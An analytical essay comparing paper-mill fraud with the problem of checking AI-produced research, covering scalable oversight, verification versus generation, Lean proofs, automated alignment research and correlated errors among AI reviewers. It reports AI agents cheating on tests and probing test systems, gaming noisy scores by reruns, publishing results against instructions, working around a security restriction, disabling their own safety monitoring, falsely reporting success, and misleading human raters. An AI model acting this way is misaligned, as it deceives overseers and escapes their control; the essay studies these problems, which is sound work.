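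A few sentences telling the models not to cheat, listing forbidden actions and threatening automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. Paper mills adapted similarly when they replaced deindexed journals with new ones.

Estimates also depend on how hard investigators look. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. Better detection may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies covered different models and runs, but NIST warns that its software may have missed cases. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise treats its counts as lower bounds, because it relies on an automated monitor to read the agents' logs.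 All five models it tested cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the institute asked them about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. An overseer therefore can't rely on asking the agent.

AI agents may copy a cheat even after it has been caught. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and in a test where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A record of rejected work can evidently serve as examples. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would remove those examples, though people would need to keep a copy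 elsewhere to learn from.

### Tests that reject correct work

Checks can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, in which a set of tests decides whether each solution passes. OpenAI paid programmers to remove unfair problems from it in 2024. In February 2026, the company announced that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned.

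OpenAI chose problems that its model was struggling with, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. A model that passed one of these may have remembered the original solution, and could therefore outscore a competent programmer who had not seen the answers.

A faulty test does more damage in training, where the score changes the model. If a test rejects correct solutions and accepts a shortcut, training on it discourages correct solutions and rewards the shortcut, which can contribute to reward hacking.

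One response is to measure what maintainers care about. The coding company Cognition asked experienced open-source maintainers to write the grading criteria for its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which cover design and thoroughness as well as correctness. A solution that fails an essential requirement gets zero. When the benchmark came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These are weighted scores, so they don't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes, but they suggest that much AI-written code still needs work before a careful maintainer would accept it. This grading takes expert time, which overloaded projects lack.

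### When everyone assumes somebody else will check

When several groups share the checking, each can come to rely on the others. Editors trusted authors, database operators trusted editors, and it wasn't clear who should check that references existed. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to act on a problem when others could deal with it.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar pattern among AI agents. The researchers gave the same task either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

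No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer who had tested only single agents, or only one kind of task, could not have predicted how a team would behave.

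The records of the sepsis runs suggest an explanation. Each coder worked on one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data. Teams also found harmful results less often and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on average. Among runs with similar testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference was only 4 points. However, an AI model labelled these behaviours, and in the news task they consistently explained the gap for only one model.

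Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the whole system's safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models in the sepsis task. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It raised the average sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team's.

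The two parts of this remedy seem to work differently. With a safety lead, agents tested the whole program more often and fixed more of the problems they found. The document hardly affected testing but apparently made each coder more cautious. Combining them worked less well on the news task with Claude Opus 4.6, where the team still finished 8 points behind the single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may respond differently.

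## Is checking a piece of work easier than producing it?

Almost every check on AI output relies on people being able to judge work they couldn't have produced themselves in the time available. So does scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise work too large or too hard for them to check unaided. In one such method, an AI model looks for flaws in another model's work, and a person only has to confirm the flaws it reports.

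Jan Leike, who has led research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic, assumes that "evaluation is easier than generation". His *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues that this holds in many areas of life. Football fans can tell who is playing well without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build.

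Leike thinks checking is easier than producing in academic research too. He estimates that a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment described earlier, the two committees agreed on 77% of the decisions. If alignment research is similar, AI could do most of it and people could focus on checking the results. Leike adds that if alignment research weren't easier to check than to produce, human researchers would already be in trouble, because anyone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince the others.

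AI can also help with checking. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs. Finding a bug may take days, but if a model names the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, a programmer can usually confirm it much faster. In an experiment, critiques written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. Confirmation isn't always quick, though, as Trębacz found when she spent an hour on a single comment.

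### Hard to find, quick to confirm

Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking is easier than producing. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group, and even a million users form more than 10<sup>1,185</sup> groups of 300. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can check almost instantly that they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs.

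Computer scientists call problems like this, where a computer can quickly confirm a proposed solution, NP problems. Those it can also solve quickly form a class called P. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most experts believe they are, which would mean that some solutions are quick to confirm but slow to find.

The advantage disappears if the answer is no. If no such group of 300 exists, there is no list to check, and nobody knows a quick way to confirm that in general. Similarly, reviewers can confirm a flaw that somebody points out, but it is much harder to confirm that a paper has no flaws.

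### The case against

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that people get the intuition that checking is easier from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints one word and ends will do, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

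One commenter replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If an AI submits one that is too confusing to assess, the overseer can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Another commenter's example shows how much this can help. A computer can multiply two 500-digit primes in an instant, but there is no publicly known practical way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the two primes, a computer can confirm that in moments.

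So the difficulty of checking depends partly on what evidence the producer must supply. Seifert applied the same principle when he asked authors for raw data. A mill can invent a spreadsheet, though, so raw data is weaker evidence than a pair of prime factors, which nobody can fake.

In the discussion under the essay, Wentworth argued that checking becomes hard when somebody may be trying to fool the checker, because the checker then has to be ready for anything. He thinks reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers aren't expected to catch every problem. He argued that if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that a reasonable chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful.

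Much of this disagreement is about how much damage one missed flaw can do. A single bad paper on lung cancer usually does limited harm, because doctors rely on many studies. A hidden flaw in a safety method could affect every model that developers train with it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of his differences with Paul Christiano, who helped develop scalable oversight, come from their beliefs about how easy it is to verify solutions.

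Leike accepts part of the objection. His example is a malicious AI that writes training code and plants a weakness in the new model by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it. He says that when code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Critics also point out that spotting a bad paper is easier than ranking several plausible ones. A scientist may need only an hour or two to dismiss incompetent work, but researchers can spend years finding out which of their field's plausible ideas are right. An overseer of automated research would often have to rank plausible work.

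The NeurIPS experiment supports the critics. Suppose each committee accepted 26% of papers, the conference's overall rate. Two committees choosing at random would then agree on 62% of papers (0.26² + 0.74²), so the observed 77% is a modest improvement. The actual committees would have both rejected about four-fifths of the papers they agreed on. They agreed much less about which papers to accept.

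### Easier than doing the research, harder than faking it

Leike's figure of 1,000 hours includes doing the research, which a paper mill skips. Wimmer skipped it too, and his write-up of an imaginary experiment took 54 seconds. A 12-hour review would take 800 times as long. Checking a paper can therefore be much easier than doing the research but much harder than faking it.

How hard it is also depends on what the referee wants to know.

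| Question about a paper | What a referee needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does this cited work exist? | A search that takes seconds |
| Does this genetic sequence match the gene it is meant to target? | A public database |
| Does the code produce the reported numbers? | The code, the data and enough computing power |
| Did the experiment take place? | Original records, a visit to the laboratory or a repeat of the experiment |
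| Will the finding prove useful? | Often years of further research |

A referee can't answer the fourth question from the text, however long they spend reading it, because a skilled forger can write the same words as an honest author.

One of Leike's own examples, the market for nutritional supplements, has this problem. Buyers can't test what is in the bottle without expensive laboratory equipment, and poor products flood the market. Journals that accept papers without checking that the experiments happened are in much the same position as these buyers.

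### Judging the process behind the work

When a checker can't learn enough from the work itself, knowing how it was produced helps. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls examining the work output-focused evaluation and examining how it was produced process-focused evaluation. Someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate can read it closely or find out who wrote it and how they worked, and most people do some of both.

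Process-focused evaluation has both failed and worked in publishing. Editors who trusted a respectable affiliation were judging the process, and mills fooled them by inventing affiliations and email addresses. Hindawi's investigators also judged the process when they used records of reviewer activity to find the rings. Those records were harder to fake convincingly because a ring had to look normal across many journals at once.

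For an AI, evidence about the process includes its behavior on tasks that people can check and what researchers can learn from its internal activity. An overseer then has to predict whether the AI will behave the same way on tasks that nobody can check. An AI that was deliberately deceiving its overseers could behave well whenever it expected a check. Carlsmith notes that people often have good reason to believe a human colleague is trying to do good research, but may lack such evidence about an AI. This weakens Leike's argument that alignment research must be easy to evaluate if human researchers can convince one another, since they may be persuaded partly by trust in the author.

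Carlsmith also sorts research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, and anyone can see whether the number has improved. Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge because researchers have to interpret their results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the dangers of future AI, has no such number, and no experiment can test it soon enough. People can only judge it by thinking and arguing, and they often still disagree.

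Alignment research includes all of these. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part, because scientists have a good record of evaluating empirical work. He would then use the automated researchers to test and improve methods for checking conceptual research. He is less sure how far existing methods will go. Dividing a hard problem among many checkers may not help if none of them understands the subject. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory.

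Paper mills are a reason for caution about the empirical part too. They have done well in laboratory biology because hardly anyone repeats the experiments in obscure papers, even though an experiment could in principle expose any false result. Science's good record comes largely from later work, which fails if it builds on a wrong result. Those failures can take years to appear, and an AI company that uses automated research to train its next model may not wait that long. The mills also set out to deceive. Carlsmith leaves deliberate deception aside when he compares alignment research with other sciences, and discusses it separately.

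### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case for Leike's principle, because a proof can contain all the evidence a checker needs. Ordinary written proofs still take expert effort to check. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A formal proof removes most of that work. Its author writes the theorem and every step in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

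Anyone can rerun the check, and the author's reputation doesn't affect the result. A mill could not get a false theorem through by imitating the style of a good proof, because the program rejects any proof with a missing step.

The main obstacle used to be the work of translating proofs into Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recalls that the best-known Lean projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. AI models can now do much of this work. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that finding the solutions used about $2,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's public prices. The manuscripts ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who wants to know only whether the theorems are true can skip most of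 those pages and study the formal statements and definitions.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem asks whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. A computer can quickly confirm that a choice works, but there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> choices to search. The hypothesis stated that, for some fixed positive number *c*, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps.

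Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm needs time 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), ignoring constants and smaller factors. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c* > 0. OpenAI published a Lean proof with the paper, so computer scientists could rely on the result without trusting OpenAI or the model. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simplification a month later.

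### What the machine leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, which have no negatives. Someone who forgot this could prove a different theorem about subtraction from the one they intended, and Lean would accept it. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) considers this a more serious worry than bugs in Lean itself.

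Stefan Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement the day after the announcement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he reports that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Anthropic published its own refutation. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version. Lean, which is not an AI model, also checked the proof, so the situation is better than the headline suggests. But the models could all misunderstand the printed theorem in the same way. A person can guard against that by reading the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

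People also have to compare a theorem with what its publisher says about it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and then published a Lean proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published result was narrower than OpenAI had suggested in its announcement, which Lean did not check.

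A proof checker also can't show whether a theorem is useful. Szeider calculated that the new 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation matters a lot to theorists, who had based many other results on the hypothesis, but it won't help anyone solve a practical problem faster.

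Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof, then being unable to explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. He told the story after readers complained that the mathematical manuscripts OpenAI had released en masse were badly written. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise the study of its later results, and the group working on the 3-SAT paper includes Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

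### Automated alignment researchers

Few questions about AI safety can be stated formally and proved, but some can be checked with benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from an Anthropic research programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how far AI can get when benchmarks are used to check its work. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and helping with harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train the behaviour out of a small model.

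Each training attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. A model that improved from 40% to 70%, for example, had closed half the gap. The program combined these shares using their geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would give 20%, the square root of 0.4 × 0.1. The combined score was zero if any benchmark showed no improvement, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on one and ignoring the rest.

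The best-scoring method for each behaviour also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, which covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

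Chen and colleagues caution that this was not a direct contest. The agents could see their scores and try again, but the human researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

Some agents tried to exploit that luck by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. An AI monitor and reviewer identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and 26 of the 39 involved such reruns. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some cheating because of shared blind spots. The team also notes that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

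The benchmarks also missed some possible damage. A method failed the general-ability test only if its score dropped by more than chance could plausibly explain, which in practice meant about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could have been chance, but ten out of ten suggest a real loss, which the test missed because it judged each method separately.

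People still had important work to do, mostly before the agents started. They had to choose the behaviours, inspect the benchmark questions and decide how much loss of ability to tolerate. Chen and colleagues don't expect their results to carry over automatically to open-ended research. An unknown kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark, and measuring a problem that appears only after an agent has worked for days would take much longer than their 30-minute training runs.

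### Work without a quick test

A hard-to-check task has no quick objective test of success, so people have to judge the result by argument or expertise. Examples include choosing a research direction and deciding whether the evidence justifies releasing a model. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that Anthropic made little progress on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", although it devoted much of its 2025 scalable oversight research to them. He still thinks automated research can achieve a lot, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas. For other areas, he suggests writing a scoring guide, training models against it and revising it when they learn to exploit it.

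A commenter on that essay objected that even routine tasks involve fuzzy judgements. An agent running an experiment, for example, has to decide what to plot and which odd results deserve attention. Human scientists also make such choices badly, but different groups tend to make different mistakes and correct one another. If copies of one model did most of a field's research, that correction would be weaker, and a benchmark for the finished result might not reveal the problem.

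Training probably widens the difference between the two sorts of task. Developers can improve a model through millions of attempts if a program can score each one. This is why tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify are so important for AI, according to Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly.

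K-Dense found that agents are much better at rerunning papers than at judging whether the results are sound, which fits this description. Progress on proofs and programs is therefore a poor guide to how well AI can judge research. The size of the gap is uncertain, because nobody can score open-ended work without first deciding what good work looks like, and experts often disagree about that.

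## Where does the comparison between paper mills and AI break down?

A journal deals with a paper mill from outside. It can ask for raw data, though it may get no reply. It can't search the mill's computers, order the same paper again to see whether the results change, or close the business. An AI company runs the system whose work it has to check, so it can inspect the system, rerun the same task, and shut the system down.

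### What a developer can do that a journal can't

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used these powers on a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Although it was told to post the result only in the company's internal chat, it published the result on GitHub.

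OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff turned the recorded incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions. They also added a monitor that reads a whole session and can stop it. When they replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

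A developer can retrain a model and replay old situations to see whether it has improved, which no journal could do with a paper mill. OpenAI's replays were inexact, though, because a model's choices are partly random and OpenAI couldn't rebuild each situation perfectly. Pausing the model didn't withdraw its work. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone may have downloaded a copy.

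Only the developer has these powers. A manager who receives an AI-written report by email knows no more about how it was produced than an editor knows about a manuscript. The developer also has a commercial interest in keeping its product available, much as Hindawi had in continuing its special issues. A model is harder to pause when it brings in most of the company's income than when only a few employees use it.

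A developer can also give a model the same task many times, which exposes random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose the right answer to a calculation is 10. One model answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, while another always answers 12. Both have an average squared error of 4. Averaging the first model's answers gives 10, but averaging the second's gives 12, and its answers show no sign of a problem because they all agree.

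Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to study how models fail. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the random part. In the example, the first model's error is all variance and the second's is all bias. The team adapted the formula to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each. The random share of the error grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share of the error stayed the same or rose with model size.

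This is good news for overseers, who most need help with long and difficult tasks. However, the leading models in the study date from 2025, and the random share is only a proportion of the errors, so a model with mostly random errors can still make consistent ones that repetition will not reveal.

### Errors without a motive

Paper mills deceive deliberately, and they change their methods when journals catch them. Most AI errors involve no such plan. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of capable models on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

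Accidents are easier to investigate than fraud because nobody has tried to hide the evidence. In another of OpenAI's cases, a model worked around a security restriction and explained that it was doing so, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. The people who sent Seifert fake papers gave him no such explanation.

But an error can be hard to find even when nobody intended it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents helps to establish whether the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

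Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research were scheming. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. They note that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find.

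### Why reviewers might miss them

Training on human judgements removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model makes 100 errors that reviewers each have a 90% chance of catching, and 100 that they each have a 10% chance of catching. Reviewers catch 50% of the errors overall. If training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second remain, and reviewers catch only 18% of those.

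The model has improved, and even the number of uncaught errors has fallen, from 100 to 82. But an overseer who counts only caught errors sees an 82% drop, while total errors fell by 50%. Mills go through a similar selection when journals reject their cruder fakes, but only after months of correspondence, while training can repeat the selection millions of times.

Training might also make wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on ratings described earlier. People had three minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories. After training, the model was hardly more accurate, but people accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%.

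*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later critique in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the experiment. The grader never saw the stories. During training, the model usually saw too little of a story to work out the answer, so it could raise its score only by sounding convincing. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with people. They agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. It is plausible that models learn to mislead this way, but the original experiment can't establish how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

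AI errors may also differ from human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model under test could infer the test's purpose from the file name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to look for the error, although it takes seconds to fix once noticed.

The paper-mill record suggests that unfamiliar errors can also help a checker. Phrases like "bosom tumor" became some of the easiest signs of disguised copying. An unfamiliar error is easy to notice where people already look, such as in the text of a paper, but dangerous in a place nobody reads.

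Some arguments may be beyond human judgement. Any specialist can follow a mill's paper about a gene and a cancer, even if checking it would take months in a laboratory. A safety argument for a superhuman AI might rest on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns in more data than anyone could study. For example, an agent might conclude that a new model is honest because its internal activity resembles that of earlier honest models in ways nobody can put into words. Reviewers could then judge the conclusion only by the agent's past record. This is a forecast, and the problem matters less where a proof checker such as Lean can verify the argument.

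The fourth reason is that AI agents may make the same errors because they share training data, methods or even an underlying model. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper reports a result twice as likely to come from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If the shared theory means all ten provide only as much evidence as one, the probability is 33%, so an overseer who treats them as independent will be far too confident even if no single paper contains a mistake.

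Overseers who know about these problems can trust AI research less, perhaps giving a thousand AI-written papers the weight they would give ten by people they know. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. But they need some idea of how much less to trust it, and in most fields people learn that by seeing which results hold up in use.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that direct feedback is often less safe to obtain. The most direct way to learn whether a powerful AI is safe is to let it act freely and see what happens. There is time to retract a bad cancer paper, even if the process is slow, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error. Limited trials like OpenAI's are a compromise because they produced real failures while few people had access.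 They work best while models' failures are still easy to recognise.

### Five checks or one?

A developer can run five automated checks on a piece of work for little more than the price of one. How much the extra checks help depends on whether they miss the same faults as the first.

Suppose five checks each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given fault is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about one in 3,000. If the checks are identical, they all miss the same faults, so together they still miss 20%. An overseer who assumed that identical checks were independent would underestimate the share of faults missed by a factor of more than 600.

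If instead half of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all the checks share, 10% of faults escape all five and would also escape fifty such checks. The blind spot limits how far adding checks can reduce the share of faults that escape, as corrupt editors did in the earlier model of peer review, but it can exist without any corruption.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) suggests how much AI reviewers' misses overlap. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers. Each caught between 30 and 71 errors, and together they caught 93. If their misses had been independent, the chance of an error escaping all eleven would have been about 0.015% (the product of the eleven miss rates), so together they should have caught all 100.

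The other seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. Without those statements, a careful reader would ask whether the authors had left out unfavourable results, but none of the systems raised this concern. Rerunning the general-purpose models three times found no further errors, so these misses were consistent rather than random.

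Several of the eleven were versions of the same model, and any group of reviewers would miss some of the same errors because some are harder than others. Litvak also didn't verify every planted error by hand. Even so, seven misses are hard to reconcile with a prediction close to zero. Using several systems still helped a lot, since the best one alone missed 29.

Choosing models from different companies may not remove the overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers in cases where the correct choice was known. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula given earlier for correlated checkers, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

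Three much stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues' larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference between strong models from the same company and strong models from different companies.

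Mixing strong and weak models worked better. Adding five small models to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. With 400 questions, that gap could be due to chance, but it illustrates that a varied panel isn't necessarily more accurate.

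People may add more variety to checking than another model would. They also miss many faults, but they seem to miss different ones from AI. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. In 109 of the 139 cases (78%) where people and AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. About a quarter of the human comments were about missing material, compared with 5.4% of the AI's. All eleven of Litvak's systems also failed on this kind of fault.

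*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a method that looks for contradictions in models' answers, such as incompatible replies to a question and its negation. The method can expose some shared errors, but it misses false beliefs that the models all hold consistently, because their answers don't contradict each other.

### Agents with access to their own checks

Paper mills had to reach the people who checked them, through bribes, invented identities or special issues. An AI agent may already have access to the software that checks it, because companies use agents to write and maintain their code. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

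A bribed editor knowingly undermines peer review, while an AI agent might remove a check because it misread an instruction or because the check was in the way of its task. Work goes unchecked in both cases, but the motive matters for preventing a repeat. The threat of dismissal might deter an editor but would do little to deter an agent.

A compromised monitor could also do more damage than a corrupt editor. An editor can accept only the papers they handle, and even the whole group of suspicious editors at *PLOS ONE* had handled few of its articles, whereas one monitor may watch every agent in a company. However, a developer can put the monitor where the agents have no permission to change it. A journal can't do the same with its editors, because deciding which papers to accept is their job.

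### Can a record of detected fraud support forecasts?

The evidence about paper mills comes almost entirely from detected fraud. A mill that drew new images for every paper and cited only real work might not appear in it. Sceptics can therefore object that the evidence describes careless mills, and that nobody should use it to predict how AI will fare against its checkers.

The public record also leaves out most of the fakes that journals stopped. Suppose a journal receives 100 fake papers, rejects 60 and publishes 40, and readers later expose 10 of these. All 10 passed peer review, so someone looking only at the record might conclude that review always fails, even though it stopped most of the fakes. The record would look the same if the journal had published all 100 and readers had exposed 10, so we can't tell from it how often review works.

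Automated checkers produce a similar bias. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Nearly every AI reviewer caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so a list of the errors they caught would make the typical error look more blatant than it was.

Litvak discusses correcting for missed errors by dividing the number found by the detection rate. If a checker catches 10% of a certain kind of error and finds five, there are probably about 50. The correction fails when the detection rate is zero, as it was for some of his omissions, because the checker finds none whether there are five or five thousand. Investigators have the same problem with a paper mill that no existing method can detect.

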